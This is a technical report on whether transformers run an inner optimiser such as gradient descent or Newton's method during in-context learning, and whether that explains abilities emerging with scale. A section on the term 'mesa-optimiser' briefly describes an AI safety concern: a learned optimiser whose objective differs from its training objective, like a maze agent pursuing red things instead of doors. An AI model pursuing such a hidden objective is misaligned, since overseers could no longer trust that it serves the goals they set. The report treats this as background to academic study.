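# Can an inner optimiser explain why larger language models gain new abilities?

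## What is to be explained, and what would explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. It can pick up a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its stored parameters, which is called in-context learning. Larger models can also do things that smaller models of the same design could not, such as three-digit addition. If a language model runs a small learning algorithm of its own, an "inner optimiser", while it processes its input, then a larger model might run a better algorithm and so gain new abilities. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review of the early research, speculates that small models may apply simple learning algorithms to their input and larger models more sophisticated ones. A competing account is that the model infers, roughly as a Bayesian statistician would, which of the tasks in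 its training data the examples come from, without running a learning algorithm.

### Inside a language model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. In GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, a token averages about 0.7 words. The network then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers have two parts.

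The first part is self-attention. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the corresponding value. A step called softmax makes the weights add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. The second part, the feedforward block, transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector that came in, so a vector changes incrementally as it passes through the layers. Information passes from one token to another only through attention, so any mechanism for learning from examples in the text must use it.

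A forward pass runs the input through the model's layers, from first to last, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and pretraining sets them. During pretraining the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction error gradient descent changes the parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the error. The pretraining loss is the error that remains on unseen text. "Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of GPT-3. The smallest had 125 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the largest had 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.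 A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the length of its vectors.

A prompt is the text that a user supplies. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. The first line is "Albert Einstein was German", the second is "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the third breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The two complete lines convey the task without any instruction to state a nationality, and the model's weights do not change. This is a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains a question or an instruction but no worked examples.

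Brown and colleagues describe in-context learning as an inner loop, in which the model adapts to a particular prompt within a forward pass. Pretraining is the slow outer loop, which changes the weights. They deliberately leave open whether the model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Much of the later research has tried to settle that question.

### Abilities that appear with size

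Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but performance on particular tasks often changes less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper adds that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. Performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rises well above chance past some threshold.

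Three-digit addition is the standard case. Brown and colleagues gave every version of GPT-3 the same 2,000 sums and counted only exact answers. The 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than 10% right and the 175-billion-parameter version 80.2%. Memorisation explains little of this, since only 17 of the 2,000 sums turned up in a search of the training data, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one. Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, where scores first left the floor, and that of LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. (Anyone who wants usable addition would put GPT-3's threshold a good deal higher. The definition does not fix how far above chance an ability has to be before it counts as present.)

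Their other main case is multi-step reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model worked examples that spell out intermediate steps before the answer. On math word problems, it did no better than ordinary prompting until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

These thresholds come from models from 2020 to 2022 and are not fixed. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them. They also recount that GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, which led Brown and colleagues to suspect the architecture or the training objective. The failure was misleading, because PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. Some researchers think the sudden jumps come largely from all-or-nothing scoring, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates.

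### Three changes that come apart

People often treat in-context learning and emergent abilities as the same thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists "Emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions in use, and attributes it to a tacit consensus in the media. At least three separate things are involved.

One thing to explain is that in-context learning appears at all, which takes hardly any scale. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, from a single-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Every model with more than one layer, whether it had two layers or 40, gained most of this advantage in a short stretch early in training.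 In the same stretch, these models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

In-context learning also improves with size, at least on some measures. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores often widens as models grow. In one of their tasks, the model had to recover a word with a random symbol or space inserted between its letters. The largest GPT-3 succeeded about 8% of the time with no examples and about 67% of the time with a hundred, and larger models gained more from each additional example. Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning improved with size even in small models trained on artificial data, and even when the larger models had no lower pretraining loss. But it barely improves on the measure Olsson and colleagues used. After the early change, the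 gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token is about the same in a tiny model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better throughout, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens. So larger models are better in-context learners on few-shot tasks, but it is doubtful that they are on running text.

Arithmetic is one of the other abilities, and examples in the prompt do help with it. On four-digit addition, the largest GPT-3 scored 4.0% with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with more. But Brown and colleagues report that, across the arithmetic tasks, the largest model with no examples clearly beat every smaller model that had them. Better use of examples cannot account for that difference. The model still has to interpret the question in a zero-shot prompt, so in-context learning in a broad sense is not wholly absent. Even so, the largest model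 must have had much of its gain in arithmetic before it saw any examples.

### The two hypotheses

According to the inner-optimiser hypothesis, pretraining creates a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, that runs in the forward pass. That algorithm fits a small temporary model to the examples in the prompt, and the temporary model makes the prediction.

According to the Bayesian hypothesis, the model learns a set of tasks during pretraining, each with a prior weight that reflects how common it was in the training data. The examples in the prompt shift weight towards the tasks that fit them well, and the model predicts using the resulting posterior weights.

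In the nationality prompt, "Marie Curie was" could continue with "Polish", "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". An inner optimiser would start with a rough rule for getting from a name to the next word, adjust it to work better on Einstein and Gandhi, and then apply it to Curie. A Bayesian learner trained on many biographies would find that naming nationalities fits the first two lines much better than naming occupations, and would give Curie's nationality. Under both hypotheses, the model must have learned in pretraining that Curie was Polish, because the lines about Einstein and Gandhi don't contain that fact.

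Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed the gradient-descent version of the inner optimiser. They conjectured that language models work similarly, but expected their findings on simplified transformers to explain only a limited part of the process. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, investigated a broader version in which the algorithm need not be gradient descent. The Bayesian hypothesis goes back to Xie and colleagues. The inner-optimiser and Bayesian hypotheses can both be true, since a model could reach a Bayesian answer by running an optimiser that converges on it. Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformers' predictions approached Bayesian ones as depth and width grew.

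### Where "mesa-optimiser" comes from

Research on inner optimisers often uses the word "mesa-optimiser", which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced in an analysis of AI safety, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search. Gradient descent during training is an optimiser, which they call the base optimiser. If training produces a network that runs its own optimisation process, that network is a mesa-optimiser. The prefix comes from a Greek word that they translate as "below" and contrast with "meta". They were concerned that the network's objective could differ from the one used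 in training. For example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might actually be heading for red things.

The literature on in-context learning uses the term "mesa-optimiser" with little of the original concern. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use it to stress that the mechanism arises through training and is not part of the architecture. Their mesa-optimiser fits a linear model, essentially one matrix of numbers, to the sequence so far by reducing the squared error of its predictions. The matrix exists only in the network's activations, and each new sequence needs a new one. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) uses the term in the same way. These mesa-optimisers don't make plans or have aims in the world, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing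 a subagent inside the network. They also fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition only loosely, because a layer that performs one step of gradient descent does not compare candidates, and its objective is implicit in the weights, whereas the definition requires an explicit one. This report uses "inner optimiser" because the term implies less.

### What an explanation has to show

Even if some transformer contains an inner optimiser, several further steps are needed to explain why larger language models gain new abilities, and the same is true of the Bayesian hypothesis.

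An inner optimiser can explain new abilities only if real language models contain one. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent with a fixed number of layers, and then trained transformers of up to 16 layers on sequences of 40 numerical input-output pairs. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments examine what training on linear regression problems produces, but pretraining on web text could produce something else.

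The mechanism also has to get stronger with scale, because one that works equally well in small and large models cannot explain a difference between them. Induction heads, for example, matter for in-context learning, but two-layer models already have them, so their presence alone cannot explain what larger models gain. An inner optimiser could at least get stronger with depth, since Akyürek and colleagues note that a transformer can implement n steps of an algorithm with n times as many layers as one step needs.

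Finally, the strengthening of the inner optimiser has to cause the new abilities. This is the hardest thing to establish, because so much else changes when a model grows. Wei and colleagues point out that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with many layers. Extra depth could then improve both an inner optimiser and arithmetic without either improvement causing the other.

A detailed rival explanation does not involve in-context learning. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with novel tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In a simpler regression setting, they observed why. A small model learns a little about a rare task each time it appears, but updates for common tasks then overwrite what it learned.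 In a large model, the common tasks soon have all the capacity they need, so their updates weaken and what the model learns about the rare task accumulates. The larger language models showed the same reduced interference between tasks. If multi-digit addition is rare and complex in web text, which seems likely, it might appear with scale for this reason alone, with no change in how models use their prompts.

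Showing that in-context learning and arithmetic improve together therefore proves little. For any emergent ability, Berti and colleagues ask whether an identifiable circuit tracks it, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Intervention matters most for the link to new abilities, because weakening the supposed optimiser in a large model should also weaken the abilities that depend on it. The rest of this report covers how each mechanism would work and what it predicts, then whether an inner optimiser exists, whether it grows with scale, and whether it explains the new abilities.

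## How can a transformer run gradient descent while reading a prompt?

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so gradient descent on the prompt has to work on a temporary model in the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single attention layer can perform one step. The layer changes the vectors that represent the examples, which has the same effect on the prediction as changing a weight in the temporary model.

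### One step of gradient descent

Take a prompt with three pairs of numbers, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), followed by the query 4. The rule is doubling, so the answer should be 8. The temporary model has a single weight w and predicts y = wx. Its loss on the N pairs in the prompt is half the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss, meaning how fast it rises as w rises, is (1/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent moves w in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on a step size η:

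Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Suppose w starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The errors are −2, −4 and −6. Multiplying each by its input gives −2, −8 and −18, which add up to −28. So Δw is 0.1 × 28/3, or 0.933, and the prediction for the query is 0.933 × 4 = 3.73.

Changing the targets instead of w gives the same result. After the step, the error on a pair is (w + Δw)xᵢ − yᵢ, which equals wxᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ). So the weight can stay at 0 if 0.933xᵢ is subtracted from each target. The targets 2, 4 and 6 become 1.07, 2.13 and 3.20, the part of each target that the step has not accounted for. An attention layer can't change weights, but it can carry out this version of the step, which only requires changing the numbers in a token's vector.

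### The same step in an attention layer

The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The weight on each value is then the dot product of its key and the query, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Most proofs in this field use linear attention because it is simple enough to solve exactly.

Each example is one token, whose vector holds the input and the target: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6). The query token is (4, 0). The construction's matrices set each token's key and query to its input x, and its value to wx − y, the temporary model's error. With w at 0, the three examples' values are −2, −4 and −6. A final matrix multiplies the head's output by η/N.

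For the query token, the products of key and query are 1 × 4, 2 × 4 and 3 × 4, or 4, 8 and 12. The head multiplies each value by the matching product and adds up the results: (−2 × 4) + (−4 × 8) + (−6 × 12) = −112. Multiplying by 0.1/3 gives −3.73. The layer adds this to the empty slot in the query token, and the readout at the end of the network flips the sign to give 3.73.

This is the same number gradient descent gave, because both calculations add up the same terms, yᵢ × xᵢ × 4. Gradient descent adds up the yᵢxᵢ to get the weight w, then multiplies w by 4. Attention multiplies each xᵢ by 4 and by yᵢ, then adds up the results. The order doesn't change the answer, so the layer never has to compute w.

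The head updates the example tokens in the same way, and each target shrinks by the amount worked out above. A second layer with the same matrices then takes another gradient descent step on what remains of the targets.

| Second number in the token | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (1, 2) | 2 | 1.067 | 0.569 |
| Example (2, 4) | 4 | 2.133 | 1.138 |
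| Example (3, 6) | 6 | 3.200 | 1.707 |
| Query 4 | 0 | −3.733 | −5.724 |
| *Implied weight w* | *0* | *0.933* | *1.431* |

After two layers the prediction is 5.72, against a true answer of 8. (No vector in the network contains the number 1.431. One can only infer it from the predictions.)

With a step size η of 0.1, each layer removes 47% of the remaining error in this prompt. A step size of 3/14, about 0.21, would remove all of it in one layer. But if the inputs were three times as large, even a step size of 0.1 would overshoot and more than triple the error. In the construction, the step size is part of the layer's trained weights, so it can't adjust to each prompt and has to suit the typical training prompt.

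The first layer can be described without mentioning gradient descent. Its output is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the query, which is what attention computes anyway. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer amounts to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts from the answers to similar cases. They argue that this description is too limited for deeper models, because later layers work on targets that earlier layers have already corrected. That seems right, because the second column of changes in the table depends on the errors left over from the first, and a plain similarity-weighted sum has no such feedback. But since kernel smoothing already describes a single layer, results from one-layer models are weaker evidence of optimisation than they may seem.

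Unlike a language model, the construction has no softmax and needs the input and target to be in the same token. Each example token draws on all the examples, including later ones, whereas a language model's tokens can draw only on earlier ones. The query token also supplies no key or value.

### Do trained transformers find this solution?

To see whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each problem had ten examples, whose inputs were lists of ten numbers between −1 and 1 and whose targets were generated by new random weights. On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer had the same loss as their hand-built layer, whose step size they had tuned, and made almost the same predictions.

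Two different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, the trained matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones. Averaging the two sets of weights didn't raise the loss either. On inputs larger than any in the training data, the trained and hand-built layers got worse in the same way, as expected if both used a fixed step size. This is very direct evidence for the mechanism, though only in the simplest possible model. The match also depended on varied training data. A layer trained on a very small fixed set of problems did not match gradient descent, while one trained on more than 2,048 problems matched it almost perfectly.

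Models with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because of how they handle the curvature of the loss. When inputs have several components, the loss is steeply curved in some directions and nearly flat in others. A step size small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress in the flat ones. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained layers reduce this problem by changing the inputs as well as the targets. Each layer replaces an input x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X holds all the inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number set in training. This changes a curvature of λ to λ(1 − γλ)². In models that trained on 25 examples at a time, γ was 0.099. With γ at 0.1, curvatures of 1 and 5 become 0.81 and 1.25, so one step size can work well in both directions.

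They called this method GD++. It described a two-layer model almost perfectly when both layers shared the same weights. For a five-layer model with separate weights, they had to fit ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer, and the method's predictions again closely matched the model's. But averaging the weights no longer worked, so the evidence for deeper models comes mainly from their behaviour.

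With feedforward blocks, a transformer can use linear regression to fit nonlinear functions. A linear model of x can't fit a sine wave, but a feedforward block can first turn each input into a longer vector of features, and the attention layer can then fit a linear model to those features. In one experiment, a transformer was trained on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points from each. It produced nearly the same curves as a control model trained with its attention layer fixed to the gradient descent construction, both before and after the attention layer's update. In this arrangement the prompt changes only the final linear stage, so the inner optimiser can only recombine features learned in training.

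The standard parts of a transformer worked less well. A single softmax head could not match one gradient step. When the query-key products are small, softmax weights are roughly the linear weights plus a constant, and the constant distorts the sum. Subtracting one head's output from another's can cancel the constant. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-head layer, the heads' unwanted entries had opposite signs and almost cancelled out. The layer came much closer to gradient descent but did not match it. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before attention in most transformers, also made the results worse.

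In text, a question and its answer take up different tokens, so the researchers also trained a model on inputs and targets in alternating positions. Although it had two layers, it matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring token. They concluded that the first layer copies each target next to its input and the second then takes the gradient step. They used softmax attention in the first layer because they could not get this to work with linear attention.

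### Faster methods than gradient descent

Standard transformers with many layers reach solutions that a few steps of gradient descent would not. Akyürek and colleagues gave trained transformers regression problems with eight-component inputs and compared the answers with those of textbook methods. The methods were easiest to tell apart with fewer than eight examples, because many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly and different methods give different ones. For instance, if the only example has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit. Ordinary least squares, the standard exact method, gives the smallest weights, (1, 1). A 16-layer transformer made nearly the same predictions as least squares, with a squared difference of less than 0.01. Its predictions were much further from those of a single gradient step, a single pass of gradient descent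 through the examples and a nearest-neighbour rule.

The best match depended on the model's size. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. (In the doubling example, a penalty of 1 would give a weight of 28/15, or 1.87, instead of 2.) Models with eight or more layers matched least squares. With noise added to the targets, the large model behaved like ridge regression with the correct Bayesian penalty for that amount of noise, so the result fits both hypotheses.

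Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that predict a particular quantity from a model's internal activations. They probed for two quantities that a regression algorithm would need: the sum of inputs times targets, which is 28 in the doubling example, and the final weights. The probes could recover the sum from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. But a linear probe did worse than a two-layer one, so the model does not store these quantities as plainly as the hand-built constructions do. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and later layers might not use it. The researchers called this part of their evidence preliminary.

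Many procedures end at the least-squares solution, so matching it does not show which one the layers follow. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues looked at how fast the layers approach that solution. They used a 12-layer softmax transformer of the GPT-2 design and a test from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), in which the inputs have 20 components. They froze the model and trained a separate readout for each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. Then they worked out how many steps of each textbook method came closest to each layer's predictions.

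The method that fitted best was iterative Newton. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, and second-order methods such as Newton's also use its curvature. In the doubling example the exact weight is 28/14, where 14 is the sum of the squared inputs, S. Newton's method avoids the division by improving a guess M at 1/S, replacing M with 2M − M·S·M each time. A first guess of 1/30 gives the weight 28/30, or 0.933, which is also the result of the first gradient step. From there the two methods go as follows:

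| | Start | 1 more step | 2 more | 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.933 | 1.431 | 1.697 | 1.838 |
| Iterative Newton | 0.933 | 1.431 | 1.838 | 1.987 |

Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by 0.533. Each Newton iteration squares the error, measured as a fraction of the right answer, so the total number of gradient steps needed to match Newton's method doubles with each iteration.

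Fu and colleagues found that each layer from the third to the ninth advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations. Some of these layers advanced it as far as hundreds of gradient descent steps would. On badly conditioned data, where half the directions had a hundred times the variance of the other half, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could carry out at one step each. The transformer's final prediction still matched the result of 21 Newton iterations, as it did on ordinary data.

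Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k iterations of Newton's method. The proof does not describe their trained model, because twelve layers would allow only four iterations by this construction, and the trained model did the equivalent of about 21. The model's progress from layer to layer similarly matched that of BFGS, another second-order method, and they claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

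This account is closer to the gradient-descent one than Fu and colleagues imply when they present the two as rivals. GD++ already uses curvature, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that its change to the inputs resembles a crude approximation to inverting a matrix, which Newton's method does more thoroughly. Fu and colleagues also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. For this model and task, their results rule out one plain gradient step per layer. They are still compatible with an inner optimiser in the broader sense, though a better one than the original construction.

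### Next-token prediction

These experiments trained transformers on regression problems and then tested them on the same skill. In their 2023 paper on mesa-optimisation, von Oswald and colleagues asked whether training on next-token prediction alone would produce the same mechanism.

Their training sequences were lists of vectors. A hidden matrix turned each vector into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so to do well, a model had to work out the matrix from the sequence so far. Each pair of neighbouring vectors is a training example for the temporary model, with the earlier vector as the input and the later one as the target.

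To do this, the network must first combine information from neighbouring tokens in a single token. Training produced this binding step in the first layer. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position, and that layer attended only to the current and previous tokens. In another version of the task, each vector showed only part of the system's state, so one earlier vector was not enough to predict the next. The first layer then bound several earlier tokens together, as the theory predicts. The binding step is the same operation as the first half of an induction head, but the later layers fit a linear model instead of looking for a match to copy.

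The later layers can't repeat the step from the worked example, because each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The token (1, 2) would have only its own error to use, and its target would fall by 0.067 instead of 0.933. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out a different procedure. Most layers leave the targets unchanged and rescale the current input to correct for curvature, and a single gradient step then produces the prediction. In the doubling example, the rescaling divides the query by 14, the sum of the squared inputs. A single step with scale factor η/N = 1 then gives 28 × 4/14 = 8, the exact answer. For vectors, the division becomes a matrix inversion, and each layer brings the input closer to the correct result.

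Several kinds of evidence suggest that trained models do something like this:

- A single linear attention layer ended up with weights that implement one gradient step almost exactly.
- In deeper models, linear probes recovered the next token more accurately from each successive layer. They also recovered the rescaled input more accurately, and that is a more specific sign, since there is little other reason for a network to compute it. Both results held for full transformers with softmax, feedforward blocks and layer normalisation.
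- The errors of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell with the length of the sequence in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of the theoretical procedure. The researchers had tuned the procedure for accuracy and not to imitate the transformers.
- They replaced softmax layers one at a time with linear ones that they had trained to copy them. With large enough input vectors, the loss hardly changed for any layer after the first. The first layer, which does the binding, really did need its softmax.

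The replacement test is the strongest of these for full transformers because it changes the network and checks the result. It shows that the later layers are nearly linear, which the theory requires and matching by induction heads does not allow, but it does not show that they perform this particular algorithm. For six-layer linear models, the researchers could compress each head's 3,200 parameters into 16, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as any known optimiser.

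They then gave the trained models ordinary regression problems, which the models had not been trained on. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so next-token training had produced some few-shot learning as a by-product. The learning was imperfect because the binding step joins every token to the one before, even when the two are unrelated. If the doubling prompt appears as 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, this step produces the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3) along with the three true ones, and least squares on all five gives a weight of 1.29 instead of 2. A trained separator token between the pairs improved the results considerably. The false pairs also made the error rise briefly before it fell, and other researchers had seen a similar early rise in large language models. The resemblance is suggestive, but in text the same pattern could easily have other causes.

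### Where the proofs hold

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives conditions under which next-token training provably leads to the one-step construction. The proof covers one layer of linear attention, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, and sequences in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a fixed diagonal matrix, without noise. Whether training reaches the construction depends on how the sequences start. For example, if the components of the first vector are independent and average zero, and the weights begin in a suitable diagonal form, training converges on exactly one step of gradient descent.

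Even then the resulting optimiser can be poor. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the true next vector, however long the context. This happens because the step size, η, is fixed. For a component that starts with size x, one step recovers a fraction ηx² of the right value, so a step size that suits large components is too small for the rest. Training keeps η small because overshooting on large components adds heavily to the squared error. If the distribution has a variance of 1, η settles at the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶, which is 3/15. The layer predicts correctly only when the starting vectors are much more uniform, for instance when each has a single nonzero component whose magnitude is always the same. According to the paper, more layers or softmax attention would probably overcome this.

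The paper also proves that when every sequence starts with the same vector of ones, training does not lead to the construction, and the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem. The paper's summary says this holds generally when its condition on the data fails, but the proof covers only this case. In simulations, the trained matrices had a strong diagonal with other entries filled in, which looks like gradient descent with a correction for curvature. So the negative result, like the work on Newton's method, counts against plain gradient descent but is less of a problem for the idea that the layer optimises something.

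Squared error is another restriction, since language models choose among discrete tokens and train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low probability for the correct token. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, proved that linear attention with feedforward layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way of choosing between two classes. Their result is about what a transformer can represent. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, also trained models, and they used neither linear attention nor squared error.

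In one study, the task was to sort points on a sphere into five classes, given 100 labelled points in the prompt. The classes changed with every prompt. The study showed that one softmax attention layer can take a step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with two differences from the linear case. First, the softmax layer measures similarity with a kernel, a function that falls off smoothly with the distance between two points, while linear attention uses a plain product. The kernel lets the layer fit curved boundaries between classes. Second, the step size adapts to the prompt. Softmax divides by the total similarity between the query and all the examples, so the step is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. This removes some of the rigidity that limits the linear layer.

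The softmax layers they trained made nearly the same predictions as this procedure and did better than linear layers. Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the effects of kernel width and adaptive step size separately. With the right kernel width but a fixed step size, accuracy was about as good as with full softmax attention, but the predicted probabilities were worse. With an adaptive step size but a poorly chosen width, there was little gain over linear attention. Most of the trained layers attended to the examples nearest the query and favoured their labels, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

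The gradient-descent account can therefore accommodate softmax and classification, at least for one layer with one head. But the deflationary reading is stronger here than before, because a single kernel step from zero is a vote among nearby examples. Distinguishing an optimiser from a vote would require showing that further softmax layers correct the first layer's errors, and the result does not extend to further layers. The 2023 experiments include full softmax transformers with several layers, but their data are continuous vectors from simple artificial systems, and von Oswald and colleagues note that these lack the layered structure of language.

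## What should improve with size if a model contains an inner optimiser?

In the constructions described so far, each layer performs one step of an optimiser, so a deeper model can take more steps on the same prompt. A wider model has longer vectors, which can hold a temporary model with more weights. Larger feedforward blocks can give the temporary model better features. An inner optimiser should therefore benefit from all three kinds of growth, though not on every task and not at the same rate.

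### More layers, more steps

Extra steps matter most in the flat directions of the loss, where gradient descent is slow. Suppose the examples label emails as urgent or not, and almost all the short emails come from the recipient's manager. A learner quickly finds that short emails from the manager are urgent. It takes much longer to learn whether length or sender matters, because few examples separate the two. Shifting weight from one input to the other hardly changes the temporary model's loss, so this is a flat direction.

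One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 1 and the step size is 1, a single step removes all the error in that direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, each step leaves 99% of the error, so L steps leave a fraction 0.99^L. A larger step size helps little, because any step size above 2 makes the error in the steepest direction grow.

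If every layer took one step, the smallest GPT-3, with 12 layers, would leave 88.6% of the error in this flat direction, and the largest, with 96 layers, would leave 38.1%. A second-order method, which squares the remaining fraction at each step, would leave 0.99^256, or 7.6%, of the error after eight steps.

| Curvature | Error left after 12 gradient steps | After 96 gradient steps | After 8 second-order steps |
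|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.886 | 0.381 | 0.076 |
| 0.001 | 0.988 | 0.908 | 0.774 |

Roughly speaking, L gradient steps deal with directions whose curvature is well above 1/L and barely touch those well below it. So depth should open up badly conditioned tasks, meaning those whose answers depend on flat directions, and it should do so gradually. Tasks without flat directions should gain little. (A Bayesian learner could also use depth, by narrowing down the possible tasks from layer to layer, so a gain from depth doesn't by itself favour the optimiser.)

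### Width and features

Width limits how large the temporary model can be. In the regression constructions, the temporary model has one weight for each number in the input, so the token vectors must be long enough to hold the whole input. If they are too short, the model loses some directions before the first step, and adding layers cannot recover them.

Missing features set a similar limit. For the examples (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), where the rule is squaring, the best weight for y = wx is 36/14, or 2.57. For an input of 4, this weight gives 10.3, but the correct answer is 16. More steps bring the prediction closer to 10.3, not 16. With x² as a feature, a weight of 1 fits all three examples and gives the correct answer for 4. A model that grows only in depth should therefore improve for a while and then stall at a limit set by its width and features.

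Better features would help almost any method of learning from examples, including a simple vote among similar examples, and would also help with zero-shot questions. Gains from better features are therefore weak evidence for an inner optimiser. The predictions about depth better distinguish an optimiser from other ways of learning from examples.

### When depth helps

The expected benefit of depth depends on the training data. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed deep linear-attention transformers trained on regression prompts, where each prompt has its own hidden weights. They compared three settings that differ in how the inputs vary from prompt to prompt.

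In the simplest setting, the inputs vary equally in all directions. Whether extra steps help then depends on α, the number of examples per input component. With few examples, chance makes some directions flatter than others, and extra steps help along the flatter ones. With very many examples, all directions have the same curvature, and one step of the right size solves the task, whatever the model's depth.

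Their formula gives the loss of an L-layer model as the average of (1 − γλ/L)^(2L) over the curvatures λ in a prompt, with γ chosen to minimise it. For one layer, the average is 1 − 2γ + γ²(1 + 1/α), because the curvatures average 1 and their squares average 1 + 1/α. The best γ is α/(1 + α), and the loss is 1/(1 + α). The paper prints this one-layer loss as (1 + α)^−2, which must be a slip. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) studied the same task in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, and their proof gives a one-step error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) per component, for n examples with d components. For large d this is also 1/(1 + α).

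With as many examples as components, the formula gives a loss of 0.5 for one layer, 0.375 for two, 0.161 for 12 and 0.058 for 96. Depth helps most at this ratio. With a hundred times as many examples as components, a single layer brings the loss down to 0.01. With half as many examples as components, the loss stays at or above 0.5 at any depth, because the examples give no information about half the directions.

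In the next setting, the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but the directions are the same in every prompt. Training can then store in the weights a correction that scales up the steps in flat directions. This makes all directions equally steep, so one layer is again enough for long prompts.

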